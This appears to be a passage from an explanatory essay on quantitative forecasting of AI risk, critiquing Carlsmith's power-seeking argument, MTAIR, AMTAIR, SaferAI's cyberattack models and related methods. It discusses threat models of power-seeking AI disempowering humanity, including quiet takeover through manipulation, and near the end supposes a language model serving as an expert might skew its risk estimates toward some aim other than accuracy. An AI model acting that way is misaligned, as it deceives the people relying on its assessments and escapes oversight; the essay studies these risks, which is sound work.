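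Six yes-or-no premises have 64 possible combinations of true and false, and the chain gives the probability of only the one in which all six are true. A Bayesian network with an arrow between every pair of premises would need 63 numbers, and could also represent catastrophes that happen when a premise is false. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound because it leaves out such cases, for instance those where somebody deploys a dangerous system by accident or a system that falls short of the APS definition seeks power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for them.

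He also says that the numbers are unstable. When he enters low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises in the note announcing the change. Raising premise 3 alone from 40% to about 78% would produce a total of 10%, and so would many combinations of smaller changes. Readers therefore can't tell which premises he changed his mind about, although one of the main reasons to split up a forecast is to show where such changes occur.

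The superforecasters' answers show where they disagreed with him. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he did, with a product of 42% against his 21%. But they thought these conditions were far less likely to end in catastrophe, and their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Someone who saw only the two totals might assume that the superforecasters doubted that advanced AI was coming.

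The size of the gap is less certain, because the superforecasters' combined answers for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, while their combined forecast for the whole list was 1%. Combining answers one premise at a time discards the connections each person made between premises, and some forecasters may have given totals that didn't match their own numbers. If the 1% is right, the two sides differ on the last three premises by a factor of about ten, not fifty. It is safer to multiply each person's numbers first and then combine the totals.

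### The same argument in Analytica

In 2023 Martin, Chrisman and Englander rebuilt the argument in Analytica as part of the MTAIR project. Their model has about 150 components, but its core still multiplies the probabilities of the six premises. Users set these with sliders and see how the risk changes.

The model adds estimates from reviewers of the report, whom Open Philanthropy had asked for their own six probabilities, and lets users compare them. The median reviewer's numbers imply a risk of about 9%, but the range is very wide, and a few entries are blank because the reviewer was reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown. The model also fits a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise, to represent how much informed people disagree.

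The other main addition is a set of "outside views", which use the record of similar claims to evaluate the conclusion. They include how often past predictions of catastrophe came true and how well futurists have done in general. A third consideration, which points the other way, is that humans displaced other species by being more intelligent. Users decide how much weight to give these arguments, and the software averages the resulting forecast with the one from the six premises. The outside views are therefore a second forecast of the same event, not parents of any premise, and averaging treats the two forecasts as separate even when they rest on the same evidence.

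The model also uses a new kind of arrow, a dashed one, to connect considerations that should affect a user's estimate but that the software does not include in its calculation. Changing one of these considerations changes nothing downstream until the user moves a slider.

Research fellows who discussed the model at a workshop had several objections to the chain inside it:

- **The $1 trillion step.** An AI might take over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might hand it power by legitimate means. Premise 4 would then be false even though humanity ended up disempowered.
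- **Aligned systems.** Premise 3 doesn't settle whether some developers also have safe APS systems, which might defend against the dangerous ones. Anyone who estimates premises 4 and 5 has to average over worlds with and without such defenders.
- **Vague capabilities.** The danger may depend on which abilities arrive first. If AI systems understand their strategic position before they can plan well, their clumsy attempts at manipulation could serve as a warning.
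- **Catastrophes without a villain.** Rapid technological or social change could end badly even if no AI system seeks power.

A network can handle most of these. It can represent the quiet takeover with an arrow that bypasses premise 4, and the defenders with a separate node that has arrows to premises 4 and 5. A chain can't represent either. The fellows also suggested splitting premise 3 into separate questions about whether people build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

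The model's makers hope that this kind of work can reduce polarisation. They cite a model that helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan for old oil platforms off Santa Barbara after decades of deadlock. Those organisations were choosing between options, whereas the AI model calculates the probability of a catastrophe, so it gives opponents less to agree on.

### A network written by language models

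MTAIR's members built their graphs by hand. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), the student thesis that treats MTAIR's arrows as causal, describes a system called AMTAIR that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. *AMTAIR*, the chapter on its design, divides the work into two stages:

1. **Structure.** A language model reads the text and lists its main claims, with the causes of each claim indented beneath it.
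2. **Probabilities.** The software turns the list into questions, one for each state of a node and for each combination of its parents' states. A language model answers them, using the author's numbers where there are any and otherwise interpreting words such as "likely".

A person can correct the structure before the second stage. The prompt instructs the language model to look for causes, so every arrow in the result represents a causal claim. This is a much stronger claim than MTAIR makes for its arrows, and a text that gives only evidence for a conclusion may not support it.

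The system turned Carlsmith's report into a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows, which generated more than 100 probability questions. Carlsmith had estimated probabilities for six premises. For most of the rest, the language model supplied what the chapter calls "reasonable values". For example, if incentives are strong, it gave a 90% chance that people deploy potentially misaligned systems when the AI is deceptive and a 75% chance when it isn't. Neither number is among his estimates, so the network combines his argument with a language model's guesses at what he would say.

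Some of the numbers he did supply have also changed. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, an earlier chapter of the thesis, lists six premises with probabilities in its main text and a different six in its notes. It says both sets give a risk of about 5%.

| List | Probabilities, in order | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | 0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Thesis, main text | 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.064 |
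| Thesis, notes | 0.65, 0.40, 0.70, 0.65, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.045 |

The thesis says that several versions of the report exist and that it uses the same one as MTAIR. That can't explain the main list, because its probabilities multiply to 6.4% whichever version they came from. The 2023 Analytica model also reproduces the original 5%. The list in the notes omits the premise about incentives and adds a premise about deploying misaligned systems, with a probability of 70%.

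The network has a larger error. In the excerpt that *AMTAIR* prints, humanity has a 20.8% chance of being disempowered, and catastrophe has a 95% chance if that happens and no chance otherwise. These numbers imply a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the excerpt gives 5%. Multiplying the first three premises' probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40) gives exactly 0.208, so that number is probably on the wrong node. The chance of disempowerment should be 5.4%.

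A similar error occurs when the chapter tests the system on a textbook example in which rain or a sprinkler can wet the grass. The output gives a probability of 0.322 for wet grass and 0.448 for the sprinkler. The example's conditional probabilities imply 0.453 for wet grass and 0.322 for the sprinkler, so the two appear to have been swapped. A program could catch this error and the previous one by recalculating each node's probability from its parents. The chapter leaves the detection of such inconsistencies to a future version.

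These mistakes matter because the thesis proposes that policymakers use the networks. In one worked example, a law requires safety certification before deployment, and the risk falls from 5% to about 1.2%. The calculation starts from a 70% chance that people deploy misaligned systems. The chapter attributes this figure to Carlsmith, but it isn't one of his premises. The calculation then assumes that certification is 80–90% effective, and that assumption produces most of the fall in risk.

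The chapter leaves comprehensive validation to future work. The main evidence so far comes from an appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, in which Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer separately mapped a paper on how present and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost perfectly on the core structure, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. Each person took four to six hours, compared with less than two minutes for the system.

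That comparison measures agreement between two people and doesn't score the software. The thesis gives 70–80% structural accuracy as a level at which the system would be useful, not as a result. In the first attempt at extraction, about half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs produced different graphs. The author then separated the two stages, which seems to have helped, though by an unknown amount. The later *Discussion* chapter recommends the system for research with expert oversight and warns against fully automated analysis. Given the errors in the showcase example, the expert would need to check the arithmetic as well as the arrows.

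### Ten steps to transformative AGI

A chain can also forecast when AI will arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave probabilities of about 10% to 45%. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and that is already deployed at scale. These tasks include physical work, so the definition requires robots.

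| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
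| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The average step (the geometric mean) is 58%. A total of 10% would require an average of 79%, and even odds would require 93%.

The lowest number, 16% for cost, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain when they wrote, and expect at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. That would leave hardware about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so an AGI could meet the cost condition only if it needed about a thousandth or less of the computation they attribute to a brain. They give an 80% chance that the computation an AGI needs is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve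 on a logarithmic scale, the chance of needing a thousandth or less is about 17%, close to their 16%.

None of the ten steps had to happen before 2043, so events up to late 2026 have settled none of them. The strongest new evidence concerns algorithms. Models have done far better on FrontierMath than Todd expected, and METR's estimate suggests AI progress at Anthropic has sped up considerably. Both results should raise the 60%, although success at mathematics and AI research doesn't show that the same methods can learn nearly every job. They are weaker evidence about the second step, because a model can do well on a test after very long and expensive training.

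Nothing has derailed AI development so far, but that is only weak evidence about the remaining years. If the 30% risk of a disruptive war was spread evenly over two decades, three and a half years without one raises the chance of avoiding one for the whole period from 70% to about 75%.

If the first two steps, which concern software, were certain, the total would rise only to 1.7%. If the cost step were certain too, it would be about 10%, inside the judges' range. A critic who wants to use recent progress against the paper should therefore concentrate on the 16% assigned to the cost step. The critic could test that figure directly against the price of AI systems that do an hour's human work, without estimating what a brain computes.

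### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many readers distrust any forecast that multiplies a long list of probabilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Carlsmith breaks it down into three possible biases:

- People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises really have come true, so they don't raise the later probabilities enough.
- People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the total.
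- The conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false.

The second bias can be large. Suppose ten premises should each get 99%, for a product of 90%, but a cautious forecaster never gives any premise more than 95%. Her product is 60%. If she splits the same argument into twenty premises and gives each 95%, it falls to 36%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the objection. They concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they have not overlooked other routes, because they worded the steps generically and made few assumptions about how AGI would work. They also say their probabilities really are conditional. They assume that in a world on track for transformative AGI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and war and regulation would be more likely because rival countries and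 threatened workers would react.

The reply is fair on the first point, given how demanding the paper's definition is. The second is only partly convincing. One of the paper's main examples of a disruptive war is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would stop most production of AI chips. But the war step comes after the step in which chip production expands massively. If that expansion has already happened by 2043, a war that would have prevented it probably hasn't occurred, so the 70% should be higher. A footnote mentions that some steps might make more sense in another order, but the paper does not pursue the idea. Still, this objection could raise the total to at most 1.1%, which is what it would be if all five kinds of derailment were impossible.

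Carlsmith defends his approach more modestly, agreeing that the third bias applies to his argument. On the other two, he points out that a forecaster who guesses the conclusion directly can also go wrong by overlooking how many things have to happen. A flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do have many requirements.

He also tried a version with three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%. The 35% is lower than the original 40% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. Together the two numbers imply that he would give the premise only 15% without strong incentives (since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35). Working out this implied probability is a useful check on whether someone has thought conditionally.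 The shorter version has one requirement fewer, so its total should be slightly higher than the longer version's, but it is slightly lower. The difference is small enough to be rounding. He doubts that the exercise removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Other criticism concerns which outcome the list describes. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum version of the report, thought that 5% was far too low because it means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that catastrophe is the default and that many things have to go right to prevent it. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that the report frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when it should ask how humanity could reach a state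 in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this framing may bias everyone's estimates downwards.

The framing can greatly change the result when someone picks probabilities that feel comfortable. If catastrophe requires six things, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 26%, but if survival requires six such things, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. The dispute resembles the one behind Barrett and Baum's "AND/OR?" gates, since both concern whether one success is enough or all are needed.

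In principle the framing makes no difference, because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. Carlsmith rewrote his premises in positive form and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but he chose the numbers to match his original estimate. A better test would be to give the two versions to different people. Soares's list also has the opposite weakness to Carlsmith's, because it can leave out ways of muddling through. Humanity has survived earlier dangers, such as the Cold War, without first meeting a complete list of conditions for safety.

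### Spreading uncertainty over the premises

So far each premise has had a single number. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaced each of the six numbers with a range and multiplied values drawn from those ranges. The result is a distribution of risks, and most of it lies well below the original estimate. Froolow concluded that allowing for uncertainty makes the risk from AI look lower.

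Martin, Chrisman and Englander reproduced the effect in their model. With no uncertainty about the six numbers, the risk was 5%. As they widened the ranges, the median risk fell to about 0.75%.

The three safety measures in the invented example show why. Suppose now that each measure separately has an equal chance of being a bad one, which fails 90% of the time, or a good one, which fails 10% of the time. There are eight equally likely combinations:

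| Bad measures | Combinations | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 1% in half of the combinations, but the average over all eight is 12.5%, exactly what it would be if each measure had a 50% chance of failing. Uncertainty concentrates most of the risk in one bad combination without reducing the average.

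For most decisions, the average is the number that matters. A person who doesn't know which combination is real should act as if the chance of disaster is 12.5%, just as someone who draws a coin at random from a bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins should bet as if it were fair. Martin, Chrisman and Englander therefore call the apparent fall in risk an illusion. They contrast it with a similar calculation about extraterrestrial life, which estimates the probability that our galaxy contains no other detectable civilisation. That probability comes from the low end of the distribution, so wider uncertainty does make an empty galaxy more probable.

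The effect reverses if the six conditions are requirements for survival instead of catastrophe. Wider ranges then lower the median chance of survival and make catastrophe look more likely. Being less certain can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the median moves because of how somebody wrote the list.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the premises are unrelated. For two uncertain quantities x and y,

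average of (x × y) = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y,

where the covariance is positive if x and y tend to be high together. Someone who underestimates how careless AI companies are will probably underestimate several premises at once. In the example, if all three measures are good or all three are bad, the average risk is 36.5% instead of 12.5%. The median doesn't fall in the same way either: when every estimate rises and falls together, the median of the product equals the product of the medians.

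Froolow's distribution is still useful to someone who can investigate before acting. When the measures are independent, one of the eight combinations accounts for about 73% of the total risk. If an inspection found one measure to be good, the risk would fall from 12.5% to 2.5%, and if it found the measure to be bad, the risk would rise to 22.5%. The 12.5% figure alone doesn't show that one inspection could change the forecast this much.

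## Filling in the numbers, and whether splitting a question helps

A chain of six premises needs six probabilities, but each node in a network needs a *conditional probability table*, which covers every combination of its parents' values.

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes software that helps groups of beginners build Bayesian networks, and it introduces the tables with a doping example. One per cent of Olympic swimmers take a banned drug. The test catches 95% of those who do and wrongly flags 2% of those who don't. When a swimmer called Sam tests positive, the probability that she doped rises from 1% to about 32%, and a second positive raises it to 96%. Then her doctor confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%.

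That last figure depends on how often the medicine triggers a positive, which is missing from the story. Someone had to fill in the row of the table for clean athletes who take it. The 49% figure implies a rate of about 10%. If the rate were 50%, the probability that Sam doped would be below 4%. Nicholson and colleagues point out that the software makes no calculation mistakes, so its answers are correct if the arrows, the tables and the observations are.

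A yes-or-no node with n yes-or-no parents needs a table of 2ⁿ probabilities, so ten parents require 1,024. An expert who spent a minute on each would need about 17 hours to fill in one node, and many of the rows would describe combinations that nobody had thought about. Adding intermediate nodes can shrink the task. If the ten parents fall into two groups of five, and each group affects the outcome only through a yes-or-no node that summarises the group, the three tables need 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 probabilities.

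### The noisy-OR shortcut

Another remedy is to calculate the whole table from a few numbers. The *noisy-OR* rule does this for an effect that any one of several causes can produce. Each cause i, when present, produces the effect with its own probability pᵢ, and the effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Therefore

P(effect) = 1 − product over the causes present of (1 − pᵢ).

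Suppose, as an invented example, that people pursue three routes to transformative AI, which have a 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 chance of succeeding by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.72.

If people abandon the third route, the same rule gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65. Three numbers are enough to fill all eight rows of this table, and ten would be enough to fill the 1,024-row table.

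Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, illustrate a network with a traveller who is delayed 90% of the time by traffic alone and 60% of the time by rain alone. When both occur, the rule gives a 96% chance of delay. These numbers assume that nothing else ever causes a delay. A modeller who doubts this can add a catch-all cause that is always present. In the example with three routes, a catch-all with a 10% chance of success would raise the total from 72% to about 75%.

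The rule also assumes that whatever blocks one route has no bearing on the others. The three probabilities alone would allow any total from 50% to 100%. It would be 50% if the weaker routes could succeed only where the strongest one did, and 100% if exactly one route always succeeded. Routes to transformative AI probably do share obstacles, such as the price of computing. Suppose that computing is equally likely to become cheap or to stay expensive:

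| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap computing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Expensive computing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Each route has the same overall chance as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% instead of 72%. Because one success is enough here, ignoring the common cause makes the estimate too high, whereas it made the estimate too low when a disaster required three safety measures to fail together. The modeller can correct this by adding a node for the price of computing.

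Noisy-OR also builds in explaining away, so it is the wrong rule for causes that work only in combination, such as a training method that requires a lot of computing power.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Once the tables are full, software can sometimes calculate the answer exactly. For large networks, or for nodes that hold quantities such as dates and costs, it is often easier to simulate. In the earlier example of a benchmark and a forecast, a Monte Carlo simulation would go as follows:

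1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.5, scaling keeps paying off in this run.
2. Look up the matching row in each child's table and draw again. If scaling pays off, AI passes the test with probability 0.8 and transformative AI arrives by 2035 with probability 0.6. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.
3. Record what happened.
4. Repeat the process thousands of times and count the outcomes.

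Out of 10,000 runs, transformative AI would arrive in about 3,500, which matches the exact answer of 35%. The typical error from random sampling is about half a percentage point. To find the forecast after a pass, one keeps only the roughly 5,000 runs in which AI passed. Transformative AI arrives in about 2,500 of those, so the forecast is about 50%. More runs reduce the sampling error but can't correct a wrong number in a table.

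The simulation can also draw the inputs themselves from a range, which matters most for lopsided quantities. Suppose an expert thinks that a certain type of criminal group most likely has 20 members, but could have as few as 10 or as many as 150. A common formula, which belongs to the PERT distribution, puts the average at

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (10 + 80 + 150) / 6 = 40.

The average is twice the expert's best guess. If a model multiplies two independent quantities like this one, the average of the product is four times the product of the best guesses, so a forecaster who multiplies only best guesses will underestimate it.

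### Sorting cards before asking for numbers

The MTAIR team planned to find out what experts meant before asking them for probabilities. Asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is of little use if respondents understand the term differently, or if some reject the concept. The team also wanted to learn why people disagreed on disputed questions, and did not expect to find the correct answers.

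Its main tool was pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. The expert receives cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful, explaining the choices aloud. Experts can add missing terms and copy a card that belongs in more than one group. The interviewer asks why certain cards go together and whether other people would agree. The team hoped to compare the groupings and find where experts understood the subject differently. The team had not worked out how to summarise the results, except in long written discussions.

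The choice of experts depends on the node. An evolutionary biologist may be the best person to ask about the human brain, and a machine-learning researcher about algorithms. It is harder to choose experts for some questions, such as whether "mesa-optimisers" will emerge. These are roughly trained systems that pursue objectives of their own, but researchers disagree about what counts as one. People who don't already worry about mesa-optimisers may be unable to give a useful probability, so the answers would come mostly from people who are already worried.

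Interviewing an expert can change the arrows as well as the numbers. If the expert's forecast of hardware progress depends on whether early AI speeds up the economy, the modeller has learned that the hardware node is missing a parent.

The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", which are reasons to distrust the model as a whole, such as the poor record of long-term forecasting, possible mistakes in the graph's structure, the choice of historical comparisons, biases in the experts' judgements, and considerations that nobody has thought of. A user who took these seriously would put less weight on the model's result and the rest on another estimate. Suppose the model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the user's own estimate is 20%. If the user puts 60% of the weight on the model and 40% on their own estimate, the combined forecast is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. Eight of those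 11 percentage points come from the user's own estimate, which they made without a graph.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most complete recent attempt to put numbers on a network of AI risks came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Its nine models, published in December 2025, estimate the yearly economic damage from the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They show how much work it takes to get numbers even for a subject that is narrower and better documented than transformative AI.

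Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. The modellers choose representative scenarios and break each one into factors. They estimate the factors for a world without useful AI, choose measurable indicators of AI capability, and ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise. For cyberattacks, the calculation is

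yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The chance of success in each one is the chance that every step in a sequence succeeds.

The indicators are two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that the AI must find, exploit or repair. The hardest task an AI can complete is a parent of the factors below it. This accounts for some of the dependence between the steps of an attack, because a more capable AI can help with several of them.

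#### Nine experts and one scenario

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the factors for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert was asked 50 questions. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, for a total of 200 numbers per expert.

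The experts first made estimates alone, then discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and finally made a second set of estimates alone. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

Even these specialists made some odd estimates. One apparently overlooked the value that SaferAI had supplied for a world without AI and put the factor at a third of it. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of capability. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, but was 0.08 for one expert and 0.80 for another.

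The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 1, while a quantity has no upper limit.

#### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. SaferAI compared the model's answers with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

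Errors of that size compound because the formula for yearly damage multiplies three quantities. If all three were 70% too low, the total would be less than 3% of its correct value (0.3³ = 0.027). The people estimated much larger increases in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

In two scenarios, attacks appeared less damaging with the AI systems of late 2025 than with no AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives two reasons. The language model estimated that current tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and it often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetric one. Changing the range this way can lower the estimated risk even if the best guess stays the same. In the criminal group example, lowering the highest plausible size from 150 to 40 reduces the average from 40 to about 22,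 although the most likely size is still 20.

An expert checked the language model's estimates for implausible values. But only one of the nine scenarios has a full set of human estimates to compare them with, and the human estimates may be wrong too. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Its "state of the art" results assume an AI that completes 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so they describe the AI of late 2025.

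#### Which factors depend on which

SaferAI asked for the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. This is enough if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. Otherwise it loses some information about the steps before the previous one. In the earlier example of three safety measures, the chance that all three fail is 36.5%, but conditioning the third failure only on the second gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 34%.

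The simulation takes all the factors in a run from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very bad runs. Mixing answers from different experts would hide that pattern.

The models also treat the factors as independent once the level of AI capability is known, but more criminals will probably attempt an attack that has become easier or more profitable. Suppose there are either 100 attackers, each with a 10% chance of success, or 300, each with a 30% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. The average number of successes is (10 + 90) / 2 = 50. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average chance of success (20%) gives only 40.

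Statistical methods can represent such links, but experts must estimate another number for each one. SaferAI's team left the links out because estimating them poorly might do more harm than ignoring them. The team also holds defences constant in its models and has not yet tested the models against real incidents.

### What modellers have not settled

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a list of open problems from their workshop on AI risk modelling. Several concern how detailed a graph should be. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Most current models assume the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Some participants doubted that detailed models were worthwhile with so little data, because such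 models can look more accurate than they are.

Researchers also haven't agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk. If one group models a danger with a fault tree and another uses a Bayesian network, their results are hard to compare. The paper suggests keeping several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of a risk but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most, and that may be enough for someone choosing a safeguard. However, this agreement would be weak evidence if both modellers relied on the same experts or left out the same consideration.

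Validation is harder still. Analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial tests:

- **Sensitivity analysis.** The modeller changes one input and sees how much the result moves. If it hardly moves, an error in that input matters little.
- **Stability checks.** The modeller repeats the calculation with different experts' answers to see whether the same factors still matter most.
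- **Experiments on single steps.** Researchers can run a trial of how much AI helps novices with one task, then compare the result with the model's estimate for that step.

The first two can show that a model is fragile, but not that a stable model is right. An experiment adds evidence from outside the model, but only about the step it tests. The paper also recommends recording the evidence behind each assumption, so that a new model release or an unexpected incident prompts a review of the numbers it affects.

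If language models served as the experts, they would be estimating the risks of systems like themselves. A capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions, and it might then give answers that serve some aim other than accuracy.

Another approach is to ask for less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are too few past cases to support exact probabilities. The bands are easier to defend, but multiplying even a few of them produces a very wide range. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand.

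### Asking for the answer directly

When SaferAI presented its models online, a reader objected that experts would probably forecast the annual damage better if they were given a detailed description of a new AI system and asked for the figure directly. Two benchmark scores leave out much of what people know about a system. The formula also leaves out developments that could greatly change the total, such as a surge in attacks once they become profitable, or heavy spending on defence once losses mount. An expert who answers the overall question can allow for these, at least roughly.

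SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario without anyone noticing. A graph also shows which factors contribute most to the risk, which helps someone decide what to protect. To support splitting questions, the team cited a textbook that lists three studies published between 1988 and 1996. But it conceded that these studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model, and that the benefit of easier questions might disappear when the answers go through a simplified formula.

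The reader did not accept that agreement on narrow questions is an advantage. If experts agree on every input but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about something the questions omit, and the organisers' choice of formula then hides the dispute. This is a strong argument against treating consensus on the inputs as confidence in the result. It also suggests using both methods together, because if an expert's direct estimate is ten times the one calculated from her own inputs, asking her why may reveal a missing node.

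#### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI's case for explicit models rests partly on the history of nuclear power. American regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a molten core could breach the barriers of a large reactor. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, and they needed probabilities to do so.

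The result was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Critics attacked the study's estimates, and in 1979 the regulator withdrew part of its support. That year, the accident at Three Mile Island developed from the kind of seemingly minor events that the study had identified as major sources of risk.

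Probabilistic assessment later became the basis of nuclear safety regulation. Operators had to write down previously unstated assumptions, so critics could challenge a particular failure rate instead of a general claim that reactors were safe. Regulators also limited the frequency of core damage to less than one case per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

The reactor precedent supports SaferAI's argument about auditing more than its argument about accuracy. Engineers can often measure how frequently a pump or valve fails, and they can draw the connections between the parts. Wisakanto and colleagues note that modern AI systems don't divide into such components, and that an AI may find new ways to fail that nobody had diagrammed. Most inputs to an AI risk model are therefore opinions, and multiplying them improves accuracy less than it does for a reactor.

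Auditing is still valuable when the inputs are opinions. Readers could find the misplaced 20.8% in the AMTAIR network only because the network's numbers were published. The reader who criticised SaferAI also wanted experts to explain their reasoning and use explicit models where these helped. He disagreed with the team mainly because he wanted the final number to come from the experts' overall judgement instead of directly from the formula.

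### When splitting reduces error

Splitting an estimate into parts can help or hurt, depending on how accurately each part can be estimated. Suppose an expert who estimates yearly damage directly is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The expert could instead estimate four quantities and multiply them. If the four errors are independent and similar in size, their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so the typical logarithmic error of the product is √4 = 2 times that of one quantity. Doubling a logarithmic error squares the corresponding ratio, so if each quantity is typically off by a ratio r, the product is typically off by r². Splitting therefore helps if r is below √10, or about 3.2, and hurts if r is above it.

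| Typical error in each factor | Error in the product, if independent | Error in the product, if all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Factor of 3 | 9 | 81 |
| Factor of 4 | 16 | 256 |

Splitting a question helps a lot if the expert knows each factor to within a factor of two and the errors are unrelated. With errors of a factor of three, it hardly helps. If the errors all go in the same direction, splitting makes the forecast worse in every row. An expert who overestimates AI in general could easily make such errors.

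Errors in the inputs affect a forecast less when the forecaster averages over possibilities than when they multiply factors. In the benchmark example, the 35% forecast is the average of two conditional probabilities, 0.6 if scaling keeps paying off and 0.1 if it doesn't, weighted by P(C), the 50% chance that it does. Suppose all three numbers have independent errors of about ten percentage points. Each conditional probability has a weight of one half, so together they contribute an error of about 7.1 points (√(5² + 5²)). The error in P(C) is multiplied by the difference between the conditional probabilities, which is 0.5, so it contributes 5 points. The combined error is √(7.1² + 5²), or about 8.7 points, slightly less than that of a direct estimate that is also off by ten.

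The improvement disappears if the conditional questions are harder than the direct one, or if the same bias affects all the answers. For example, overstating both conditional probabilities by ten points raises the forecast by ten points. Splitting a question is most promising when the expert knows the parts much better than the whole, or when different people know different parts. A hardware engineer and an economist might each fill in one table well, even if neither could estimate the final outcome well.

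### Experiments with known answers

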